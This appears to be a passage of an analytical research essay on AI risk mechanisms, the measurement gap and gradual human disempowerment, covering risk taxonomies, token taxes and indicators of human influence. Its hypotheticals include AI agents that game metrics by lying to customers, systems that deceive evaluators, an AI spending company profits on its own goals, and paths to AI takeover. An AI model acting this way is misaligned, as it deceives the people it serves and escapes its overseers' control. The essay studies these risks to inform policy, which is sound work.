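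The competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge also depends on what being in charge means. In Greenblatt's version the disadvantage is small because B's people leave almost everything to their AI and decide only how to use the resources in the long run. A parliament that wanted to understand every law before passing it would be slower than rivals that didn't, however well aligned its AI was. Davidson is content to hand over most decisions. He compares people who insist on making them to a ten-year-old, and he thinks refusing to give control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He even suggests that, in the worst case, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed on their behalf, then take control of what the systems had won. Readers will expect a small disadvantage if they think leaders in a bunker are still in charge, but not if they think of those leaders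 as Kulveit thinks of the British king.

Two works from 2026 support parts of Krueger's model, but neither establishes how large the competitive disadvantage is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that those who don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those who do, which may threaten catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If assistants distort the values of the people on these teams, and the teams still outperform people who work alone, important work will gradually stop reflecting human values. Team A could then drift from its values without ever deciding to hand over control.

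### Davidson's best version of the paper

Davidson also tried to write the most convincing story he could for the stronger conclusion. In it, about 20 companies build frontier AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems don't seek power over the world, but they have goals their users don't share. Companies that deploy them anyway outcompete those that don't, and people adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that it is fine for an AI to use some resources as it likes, or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that direct more than 99% of what they produce toward their own goals.

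He then asked why the elites wouldn't stop this. In his story there are hundreds of them, they aren't going to die, and, given their beliefs, they see nothing wrong. Countries also can't verify each other's promises. Before one country's AI could trust another's, it would have to inspect all of the other's training data and code, and neither country would allow that because it would fear the inspector passing on its secrets.

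This story relies on misaligned AI, so Davidson wrote another in which alignment is solved. Developers can build truthful AI but mostly don't sell it, because customers and governments prefer systems that flatter them. The only people warned are the few who insist on the truth, and they control less than 1% of the world's wealth.

The second story depends on a measurement gap. The market rewards what customers like at the time, not what would serve them over the long run. If customers could see how flattery would harm them, most would presumably pay for the truth, and the process would stop. Because the story involves both mechanisms working together, it doesn't show that the loss of dependence could disempower everyone by itself.

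Davidson found both stories more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought the second unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. AI companies' employees would also want truthful systems for their own use. In notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, he made a rough guess that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

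Duvenaud is far more pessimistic. Wiblin reports that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. The two estimates are hard to compare, because Duvenaud's covers more kinds of disaster and doesn't assume that alignment is solved. He also told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by something faster, such as a coup. A coup might well leave a few people in power.

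### What would have to give way first

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, asked a more specific question in his comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He agreed that society's alignment with human interests probably relies on human labor and thought. But he considered concentrated human power, or plainly misaligned AI, a likelier result than the complete disempowerment of humanity. He named three conditions that he expected to hold and that would make complete disempowerment less likely:

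- AI systems are aligned well enough that their creators can prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements if they want to.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- No war breaks out that could destroy humanity or go on consuming its resources indefinitely.

With these in place, Roger expected the owners of capital to remain human, to know what their AI systems were doing, and to be able to change it. He accepted that any of these three conditions would be hard to restore once lost, because of the feedback between economy, state and culture that the paper describes. So he asked which would fail first, starting from today's world, where all three hold.

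Raymond Douglas, one of those authors, mostly agreed with the three conditions, but he could still picture serious disempowerment without any of them failing completely. He thought the condition on AI rights was the most important and would start to weaken first. He added that gradual disempowerment interested him partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does.

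His choice fits the rest of the dispute, since the capital argument lacks AI systems that can own property. But Davidson is probably right that competition alone wouldn't make people grant AI systems property rights, because an owner gains nothing by giving a machine its own bank account. People would have to be persuaded that AI systems deserve these rights. Duvenaud thinks this will happen eventually, because he doubts that the most productive and charismatic beings in a society can remain without legal standing forever.

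That would make culture more important to the argument than the economy. Davidson expects people who keep their money to keep control of culture too. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want to buy. He points to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence American political debate, although the people behind them have almost no money.

The commenter who brought up the beheaded kings saw a closer parallel in what those kings read. Louis XVI's court enjoyed Voltaire, though he was hostile to much of what it stood for, because no writer on its own side was nearly as witty. AI systems that argued for AI rights might win people over in the same way. But wit may be much less scarce after AGI than it was in the 18th century. The commenter suggested that if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of all AI-written material, that might be enough to make their side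 just as entertaining, and readers could then choose the side they found more appealing.

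## Which mechanism counts as misalignment, structural risk or misuse

A risk's label helps determine who works on it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind cover misuse and misalignment in their plan for making advanced AI safe, but leave out structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. If the loss of dependence on people is a structural risk, a company could carry out the whole plan without directly addressing that loss.

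The simplest classification treats the measurement gap as misalignment and the loss of dependence as structural risk. Several published schemes roughly support it, as do the people who described the mechanisms. It fails in some cases because the labels are mostly about who is at fault, while a mechanism explains why an institution acts against people.

### What each scheme asks

In early 2019, people mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly by malicious people. They object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who misused it. Stopping one criminal or retraining one careless engineer would sometimes greatly reduce the danger, but in many other cases it would make almost no difference,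 because somebody else would face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

One example of an accident with structural causes is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The crash arguably involved a measurement gap too, since a smooth ride is easier to demonstrate to a chief executive than a low risk of a fatal crash.

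Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labor displacement among AI's possible structural effects, which covers much of the economic side of the loss of dependence on people. They don't discuss the measurement gap directly. By their definitions, a system gaming its score would count as an accident, because nobody intended that behavior.

Shah and colleagues sort harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They define misuse more narrowly than usual, requiring the user to act against the developer's wishes. Misalignment requires the AI system to know that it is causing harm. If it doesn't know, they call the harm a mistake, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a line it didn't know needed maintenance. If no single actor is at fault, the risk is structural.

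Their example of misalignment is very close to Christiano's mechanism. In it, a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong. They use "know" broadly enough to cover an instinct-like bias, and even a system whose training has led it to sincerely believe that its developer is wrong. A system that learned to please its judges without planning to deceive them could therefore still count as misaligned.

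They also come close to classifying the loss of dependence. In a footnote, they class most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people, as mainly structural. They cite a 2020 work by Andrew Critch and David Krueger for the idea, and Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Applying the footnote to the loss of dependence takes only a small inference.

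In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify AI harms to a whole society by asking yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, created the technology, they attribute the harm to diffusion of responsibility. If a unified group did create it, the category depends on what that group expected and intended. The AI was bigger than expected if its creators didn't foresee a major effect on society, and worse than expected if they foresaw a major effect but not a substantial risk. Creators who foresaw harm and accepted it as a side effect showed willful indifference. Intended harm counts as state weaponization if the creators were acting for a state, and as criminal weaponization otherwise. Every case fits somewhere in this scheme, but Critch and Russell point out that this alone doesn't make it useful, since one could also sort every harm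 by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

Diffusion of responsibility includes their "production web", a scenario in which automated companies trade among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues say this scenario matches their own, so the loss of dependence clearly fits in this category.

The measurement gap doesn't fit into a single category of Critch and Russell's scheme. They tell a story about an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and more of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm and start to suspect the unemployed. People discuss some of the arrests online, which makes the next round of predictions worse. This looks like a measurement gap, because a predicted arrest is a poor proxy for being a bad employee, and it falls in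 the same category as the production web. But if a single company built a system that exploited a bad measure, the scheme would classify it as "worse than expected" if the result surprised the company and as "willful indifference" if it didn't.

In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team reviewed published stories about catastrophe from misaligned AI and sorted them by technical cause and by path to disaster. The technical causes were specification gaming, in which developers reward bad behavior during training, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal in situations its training didn't cover. The path could go through a power-seeking system or through the interaction of many systems. The team put both Part I of Christiano's post and Critch's version of the production web under specification gaming and interacting systems. They therefore treated the production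 web, the nearest thing to a pure loss of dependence on people, as the same kind of risk as the measurement gap in Christiano's post. Because they reviewed only stories in which the main source of danger was technical, they had no category for a world where every AI system does what its owner wants.

*The AI risk repository* (2024) draws on many earlier classifications, including Critch and Russell's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One scheme it lists divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AI. It fits the simple pairing well, because it treats the gaming of proxies as a way for AI to go rogue, and human disempowerment as a possible result of races in which companies and armies hand over their decisions to AI. Another scheme divides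 the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It would presumably count a system that games its score as a malfunction and the loss of dependence on people as a systemic risk. A scheme that separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones would put the two mechanisms together, since both build up slowly.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment, and adds that gradual disempowerment may come from "accumulated dependence". The phrase refers to people's dependence on AI, which is easy to confuse with dependence on people. A town can depend heavily on its water company while the company hardly needs the town, and people have the least influence in that situation.

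### What the authors call their own accounts

Christiano presents both parts of *What failure looks like* as failures of intent alignment, but who is let down varies across his Part I examples. The investors' advisers manipulate the people they are supposed to serve, so if the advisers are AI systems, this is clearly a failure of intent alignment. The corporations eventually make their money by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Whether that is a failure of intent alignment depends on their owners, some of whom would be horrified while others might be content. When the police hide their failures, it depends on whether their AI works for the public or for a chief who wants good figures.

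In a 2021 list of risks from AI, Richard Ngo instead put the story under competitive pressure to use narrow AI systems trained on easily measured targets, which would make it mainly a structural risk. He doubted that the pressure would be strong enough, writing that the biggest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve and that governments already regulated the largest industries to prevent much smaller harms.

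Christiano replied that he was predicting that measurable goals would become even easier to pursue compared with other goals, and wasn't predicting any change in the strength of competition. Ngo added a note to his post saying that his reading didn't seem to be the one Christiano intended, and that he no longer fully endorsed that section.

This exchange settles what Christiano meant, but competition is still part of his story. In Part I, some states may slow down, but they rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. A government in that position might understand the misalignment and still be unable to act on it without falling behind. The story starts with misaligned systems, and this structural pressure is part of why people can't get rid of them.

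Christiano also told Ngo that he didn't know whether AI systems would pursue the objectives used in training or unrelated goals that arose during training, and that it didn't seem to matter much. That is reasonable for his purposes, because people lose control either way. Strictly speaking, though, only the pursuit of a badly chosen training objective counts as *outer* misalignment. If the system has picked up some other goal, a better training objective might not have helped.

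In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with deliberate misuse and with sudden harmful actions by misaligned AI, which they consider the two main topics of current discussion. They state that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. They think a civilization could drift away from human interests even while each system successfully follows the local goals it was given. This could happen simply because individuals and institutions follow their own incentives, without any deliberate action by AI.

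That is almost the definition of a structural risk, and the paper's subtitle calls the risks "systemic". But its three main sections are titled "Misaligned Economy", "Misaligned Culture" and "Misaligned States", so a reader could quote the paper in support of either label.

### Whose wishes the AI fails

Asking whose wishes the AI fails to carry out helps to classify a particular case. Suppose a phone company builds an AI agent to answer customers who call to cancel, and trains it to maximize the share who are still paying a month later. The agent learns to raise its score by telling callers that it has cancelled their contract and then leaving the contract running.

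If the managers are appalled when they find out, the AI has failed the people it works for. This is outer misalignment, because the managers wanted customers who chose to stay, but the training rewarded the AI for keeping customers paying. Shah and colleagues' definitions classify the failure as misalignment if the AI knew, in their broad sense of knowing, that the company wouldn't want this, and as a mistake if it didn't.

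Now suppose the managers find out and decide to keep the agent because profits are up. The agent behaves as before, but it is now doing what the managers want, so it is no longer misaligned with them. The harm falls on the customers. A measurement gap remains because customers judge the company by what it tells them, and most would leave if they could see the true state of their contracts.

Whether this harm is structural depends on the company's competitors. Suppose ten companies share the market equally and all of them cheat. If one stops, the amount of cheating may fall by a tenth. But if that company has to raise its prices to stop cheating, and its customers all move to the other nine, the amount of cheating stays the same. Replacing one company's managers then doesn't reduce the cheating, which is the kind of situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. *Clarifications about structural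 risk from AI* equates one version of this idea with Critch's "robust agent-agnostic process", which leads to much the same result whichever people or companies take part.

This also explains why a widespread fault isn't necessarily structural. If a million cars have the same faulty brake, repairing one leaves nearly all of the danger in place, but it permanently removes the danger from that car and doesn't make any other car more dangerous. In the phone market, by contrast, if one participant stops causing the harm, someone else causes it instead.

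If the phone company has no competitors and its managers don't care about the harm, they are to blame because they could stop it at any time, and the harm isn't structural. Their behavior is hard to place in the older division between accident and misuse, because they didn't set out to hurt anyone, but a side effect they know about and allow to continue isn't really an accident. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the post to mean that this kind of negligence might account for most of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Rohin Shah commented that "accident" suggests blame to him, as when people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, while "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. If he is right about how people hear these words, calling the phone company's behavior structural would understate its managers' blame. Critch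 and Russell's term "willful indifference" describes them better.

The label can even depend on who wrote the software. Suppose the phone company rents its agent from an AI developer that forbids deceiving customers, then orders the agent to lie anyway. This is misuse by Shah and colleagues' definition, though the customer hears the same lie and pays the same bill whoever wrote the software.

The loss of dependence can harm people without anybody lying. Suppose ten factories at the edge of a town each pay $100,000 a year toward a bus line that costs $1 million, because their workers ride it. Pensioners and schoolchildren ride it too. The factories automate and stop paying, and the bus stops running. Everyone knows exactly how many pensioners are stuck at home. An owner who feels sorry for them would have to pay the whole $1 million herself to bring the bus back, which her competitors won't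 do. This is a structural harm, and each factory's AI has done what its owner wants.

But a loss of dependence isn't always structural. In the earlier example of a country whose rulers control all its output, the rulers refuse the people's demands because a strike no longer hurts the rulers. If one ruler makes that decision, changing that ruler's mind would end the harm. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the harm is structural only if a generous ruler would soon lose power to someone who spent less on the people.

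Suppose this ruler goes further and uses automated police to take away the right to vote. This is misuse in the ordinary sense, because a person intends the harm and uses AI to cause it. His opportunity may still have a structural cause. Thousands of employers and officials may have replaced people with machines over many years, mostly for harmless reasons, and no one of them could have kept the country dependent on its people by refusing to do the same. If the ruler instead abolished elections by decree and relied only on people being unable to strike effectively, it would be hard to call this misuse of AI, because he wouldn't be using AI to abolish them, even though AI would be the reason he got away with it.

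Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse might not cover the ruler, because it requires a user who acts against the developer's intent. He would meet it if he used a company's product against his citizens without the company's approval, but not if his own ministry built the system for this purpose. The ministry's system isn't misaligned either, since it does what its developer wants. The harm also isn't a structural risk if one person could have prevented it by behaving differently. A ruler who has his own system built could therefore fall outside all four of their areas. They say that the areas aren't exhaustive, and they emphasize the developer's intent because their purpose was to plan what a developer should do.

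The ministry's system would fall under state weaponization in Critch and Russell's scheme. But their questions are about a system's creators, so if the ruler repurposed a product that a company had made with good intentions, the result might only count as "worse than expected".

Better alignment would have prevented the appalled managers' scandal, but it would also make the ruler's job easier by giving him more obedient police. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some approaches could in principle avoid this.

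### Whether to keep the simple pairing

If the pairing were a rule, only two of the six cells below would contain anything. It isn't hard to fill them all.

| | Measurement gap | Loss of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A phone company's AI lies to customers, and its managers object. | An AI manager openly spends a company's profits on its own projects, and there are no human staff who could refuse to help. |
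| Structural risk | Ten phone companies lie because an honest one would lose its customers. | Ten factories stop paying for a bus that their workers no longer need. |
| Misuse | A governor has AI talk victims out of reporting crimes, so that the figures help him win reelection. | A ruler uses automated police to take away the vote. |

The AI manager is misaligned because the company's owners want the profits for themselves, but it can act against their wishes because the company runs without people. The governor knows the true crime rate and deliberately exploits the voters' bad measure of it. His plan would fail if they could see actual crime. In both cases, the mechanism explains why the harm is possible, but whether the harm counts as misalignment, structural risk or misuse depends on who wanted it.

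The best argument for keeping the pairing is that these cases are not equally dangerous. As long as people still control their institutions, they can often repair a measurement gap that comes from competition or dishonesty, for example by fining the phone companies or voting out the governor once the truth is known. Christiano thinks the problem becomes permanent mainly because misaligned AI systems seek power. If so, the version of the measurement gap that threatens everybody is misalignment. The loss of dependence, however, could continue even if every AI system did what its principal wanted, though critics such as Greenblatt expect aligned AI to help people stop it. A defender of the pairing could accept all six examples and reply that only two describe how humanity might lose control for good.

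This argument is stronger for the measurement gap than for the loss of dependence. A ruler who no longer needs his people could also do permanent harm, and Davidson considers extreme power concentration far more likely than a future in which alignment is solved and all humans lose power anyway. Classifying the loss of dependence as structural risk suggests that no one in particular is to blame, so people may not look for the ruler until he has his police. Classifying the measurement gap as misalignment can also mislead. It suggests that AI developers can close the gap by making systems that do what their principals want, but ten phone companies with perfectly obedient agents would go on lying.

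The structural category also has no clear boundary, because incentives play some part in almost any harm. Even the governor might say that his opponent would have done the same. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category could be reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would then be vague.

The word "misaligned" causes even more trouble when people apply it to an economy. We can compare what an AI system does with what its principal wants, but an economy has no principal, and nobody trained it on an objective. In the broad sense that Kulveit and colleagues use, the word covers an economy of lying phone companies, an economy that leaves pensioners at home, and a state that takes away the vote, so we can't use it to distinguish the measurement gap from the loss of dependence.

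It also leaves open which people are meant. The phone companies' shareholders are people, and the economy is giving them what they want. The same ambiguity arises when an AI system pleases its owner and hurts a thousand strangers, but the usual technical meaning settles that case because it refers only to the principal.

The broad meaning of "misalignment" is useful because it lets us ask whether a market, a ministry or an AI system does what people want, and the 2025 paper depends on that comparison. But someone who hears that the economy is misaligned could easily conclude that it needs more research on aligning AI systems, which Kulveit and colleagues say would not be enough.

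The pairing therefore fairly summarizes what Christiano and the 2025 paper each warn about, but it is a poor way to classify a new case. Naming the parties is safer. If a report says "the agent does what the managers want, and the managers don't do what the customers want" instead of "misalignment", readers won't think the software is at fault.

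## Which remedies work against which mechanism

In the 2019 comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai and Christiano sorted the same examples in opposite ways. Christiano set aside AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane as unrelated to intent alignment, while Wei Dai saw it as an extreme case of getting what we can measure. Wei Dai then asked whether there was "something we should do differently" depending on which category a problem belonged to. Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

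It matters a great deal whether a problem comes from the measurement gap or the loss of dependence, because a remedy for one may not fix the other. Perfect crime statistics wouldn't make a government need its citizens, and a police union strong enough to win any dispute might still be bargaining over bonuses for meeting a bad target.

| Remedy | Effect on the measurement gap | Effect on the loss of dependence |
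|---|---|---|
| Better measures and audits | Narrows it | Gives a warning but no new leverage |
| AI evaluators | Narrow it if people can check the evaluators | Give a warning but no new leverage |
| Laws and AI outputs that people can understand | Make errors easier to find | Keep people able to take over |
| Human officials and soldiers | Leave bad targets in place | Keep the power to refuse |
| Stronger voting rights | Leave voters judging by the same figures | Help while officials carry out the result |
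| Public ownership of AI companies | Gives the public a stake in profit, a proxy | Provides income, and control if citizens vote the shares |
| Taxes on replacing workers | Do little | Slow it |
| Taxes on AI use | Can pay for audits | Replace lost revenue but can make the state need people less |

### Better measures, audits and AI evaluators

The commenter John Maxwell suggested that developers could partly automate the search for better measures by trying many and keeping the one that generalizes best, or could choose the action that the widest variety of measures favors. If a city judged its police by reported crime, victim surveys, hospital admissions and insurance claims together, turning victims away would improve only the reported crime figure. The four measures would still share some blind spots, such as fraud that victims never notice. Somebody would also need to know the truth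 in at least a few cases to tell which measures generalize.

Audits supply those cases, and AI could make them much cheaper. If human reviewers can check 1 in 1,000 of an insurer's refusals, an AI reviewer might check all of them, including those that no patient appealed. But people still have to check the AI reviewer. And if an owner no longer needs the members, an audit doesn't give the owner a reason to help them.

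*Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if, for example, a government adopts a particular policy. If automating the tax office would reduce voters' influence, they could learn this from the forecasts while they could still stop it. However, bets are settled using a published figure, so a market in human influence would turn an index of human influence into a target.

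Requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable to people, another of the paper's proposals, would help with both mechanisms. People can find mistakes in a law they understand, and they are better able to run things themselves if they have to.

### Ways to keep people's leverage

A law that reserves certain jobs in the police, the army and the tax office for people preserves their ability to refuse an unjust order. It doesn't improve the targets they work toward, so human officers may still chase reported-crime figures. The law also has to protect their discretion, or they could end up like the Cigna doctors who signed claim denials in batches.

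Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. They expect all such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The limits prevent AI from producing some of the value it could, and the more value they prevent, the more companies gain by evading them. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least power. This objection is more convincing for factories and armies than for local police. A country that keeps human police officers may pay more for policing, but it doesn't lose customers to a country that uses robots instead.

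Stronger voting rights depend on these limits, because an election needs officials and soldiers who will carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues want faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes, but they doubt that making it easier for people to influence the state is enough. They point out that a direct democracy would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes. Voting also doesn't correct a bad measure. If voters see only reported crime, they may reelect a mayor whose police keep crimes out of the reports.

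Public ownership would give people an income from AI that doesn't depend on their work. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. The bill would also cover other companies. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* puts the threshold at $200 million in receipts from AI businesses, which include data centers and advanced robotics.

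A public fund would hold the stock and could not sell it. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, the bill would let the fund spend 5% of the stock's average value each year, and Sanders expects dividends of about $1,000 per person at first. If the whole 5% went to dividends, paying that amount would require $20,000 of stock per person.

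How much leverage the fund gives people depends on who votes its shares. If its managers answer only to the president, the president gains a say in how AI companies are run, while everyone else gets $1,000 but no say. Dividends also tend to rise with profits, so if an AI company makes money by deceiving its customers, those customers have a small reason, as its owners, to tolerate the deception.

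A government could also tax AI and pay out the money immediately. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls the choice between saving the money and paying it out the "one genuinely political fork" in its analysis. Paying it out reduces inequality sooner but leaves the public owning nothing.

### The token tax

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers commonly charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on those sales. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that bills $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so a country with no AI companies or data centers could still collect it. Companies with revenue below a certain level would pay nothing.

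Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the token counts and report the tax due. They would first compare the AI company's count with independent records. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate for that kind of model, an idea Irwin and colleagues take from Norway's taxes. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show auditors how the model generates its text. The first two methods still have to be worked out, so for now audits would need the third.

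A company can easily cheat by splitting the same text into tokens in several valid ways and reporting the lowest count. It can also secretly substitute a cheaper model or leave hidden reasoning tokens out of the count. A business that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud company to report it. To find such businesses, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips.

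The token tax also has a measurement gap, because a token is only a proxy for the value AI produces or the human work it replaces. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* objects that a token count "tracks the wrong thing" and that providers can redefine the token. It also mentions a critic's observation that prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. After one such year, a fixed charge per token that began at 10% of the price would be 2,000% of it. Irwin and colleagues' tax is a percentage, so it would stay at 10%, but each token would raise only 1/200 as much revenue.

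Greg Casar and two other Democrats in the US House of Representatives have tried to avoid the redefinition problem with the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). They introduced the bill on August 6, and it is before two committees. Osmonbekov reports that companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5%.

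In a *New York Times* interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the second measure is meant to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". At the starting rates, the token measure determines the bill only if a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, so most companies would probably pay the "token tax" on their revenue.

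The unemployment trigger is also a proxy. Official unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so the rate and the tax tied to it could stay low even if many people gave up looking.

Irwin and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the risks that a token tax could reduce, but it isn't clear that their version would slow the loss of dependence on people. They want to tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A bank that buys AI to replace its clerks is also a business customer, and if the exemption covers it, the tax wouldn't affect its decision.

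Casar's bill comes closer to taxing that decision. A company that deploys an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would owe the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists four taxes that employers would pay for automating, including a tax on layoffs. These taxes would slow replacement by making it more expensive, though an employer could avoid a layoff tax by not hiring anyone new.

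The best time to start an AI tax is also unclear. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that it is when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. That result concerns workers' incentives, and workers may have lost much of their bargaining power by then. A reasonable compromise could be a tax that starts low and rises automatically, passed while workers still have influence, though a later legislature could repeal it.

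A token tax could help narrow the measurement gap. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on AI could fund the monitoring and auditing that many regulations need but governments struggle to afford. The tax records would also show roughly how much AI each country uses.

### How redistribution shifts the burden

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Ramzanali. A tax on AI, such as a token tax, could replace some of it as people lose work. But Irwin and colleagues warn that a state living on AI revenue loses its incentive to look after its citizens, as they say oil states do, and a token tax is a form of AI revenue. They propose passing the tax before governments lose that incentive. Acting early makes the law easier to pass, but the revenue won't make the government more dependent on its citizens.

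*Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a shifted burden. People who have lost economic influence turn to the state for an income, so they rely on the state's goodwill just as it loses its own reasons to serve them. The state also gains leverage, because it can threaten to stop paying them.

Suppose a government collects 100 units a year, 75 of them from people's work, and pays people 20 in benefits. If both sides stopped paying, the government would be 55 worse off. After automation, it collects 10 from people's work and 90 from AI, and it pays people 60. People's incomes might then be higher than ever, but if both sides stopped paying, the government would be 50 better off and many people would have nothing to live on.

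The burden can shift between other domains too. If people ask the state to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, officials gain power over what everyone reads and watches, and could use that power to protect themselves. Giving voters more control over the state would help prevent this, but if AI had already changed what voters believe, giving them more control would do more damage.

Current proposals for income support would leave people in this position. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. The bill would help families a great deal, but those families would depend on Congress to keep paying.

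Casar would spend the AI tax on public jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care. He told the *New York Times* that he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic". A job does give people work they can withhold. If child care workers go on strike, parents notice the same morning. But the strike mostly hurts the parents, and the government may even save on wages, so the strike works only if the government still cares what parents think.

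Redistribution protects people better when they receive something the state can't easily take back. Shares in their own names would be harder to cancel than a monthly payment, though courts and police would still have to enforce the ownership. Income support is also safer in a country that keeps human police and soldiers, because a government that stopped the payments would depend on them to control the people who had lost their income.

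### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence over the economy, culture and politics. Most of their indicators are proxies that someone could game.

| Domain | Proposed indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of GDP | It can fall for reasons other than AI |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital | Companies may relabel what counts as AI |
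| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | An executive signs whatever the AI recommends |
| Economy | Amount of unsupervised AI spending | A company names a supervisor who never looks |
| Economy | Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centered industries | Most industries become a mixture |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people | A person puts their name on AI's work |
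| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | People hide them, or hours of use stand in for depth |
| Culture | Changes in how ideas and customs spread | AI's part in spreading them is hard to trace |
| Culture | AI's ability to move people, persuade them and invent ideologies | Developers test it too gently |
| Culture | AI's influence on its users | The company decides what to look for |
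| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Short laws leave the details to an AI system |
| Politics | AI's role in law, policy and security forces | Agencies keep it secret or add a human signature |
| Politics | Effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes | Rulers give way only on minor matters |

Labor's share of income is hard to fake, and statistical agencies were publishing it long before the paper appeared. There don't seem to be regular public figures for most of the other measures. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is a start on measuring AI's influence on users, but it covers one company's assistant, and outsiders can't repeat it without that company's data. El and Zou's experiments on winning over audiences test one of the abilities on the cultural list, mostly with simulated people.

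Lawmakers have also begun to count lost jobs, a measure closely related to the paper's indicators but not among them. A report by the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) found 54,694 job losses in 2025 with AI cited as a factor, or about 5% of announced cuts. A company might blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or leave AI out to avoid criticism. Osmonbekov mentions a bill that would require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. This would make the figures more complete, but companies would still have some room to choose the reason they give.

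Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, turns several of the cultural indicators into formulas but doesn't collect the data to fill them in. One formula averages the share of choices about what to show people that humans meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's audience. If people oversee 80% of the choices on a channel with 3 million viewers and 20% on one with 1 million, the score is

(3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65

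Oversight counts as meaningful only if a person can overrule the algorithm and the recorded rate of overruling meets some minimum. An editor could meet a 5% minimum by rejecting 1 in 20 recommendations, all of them harmless, while approving every one that matters. An attentive editor whose algorithm rarely made a mistake would fall below the minimum.

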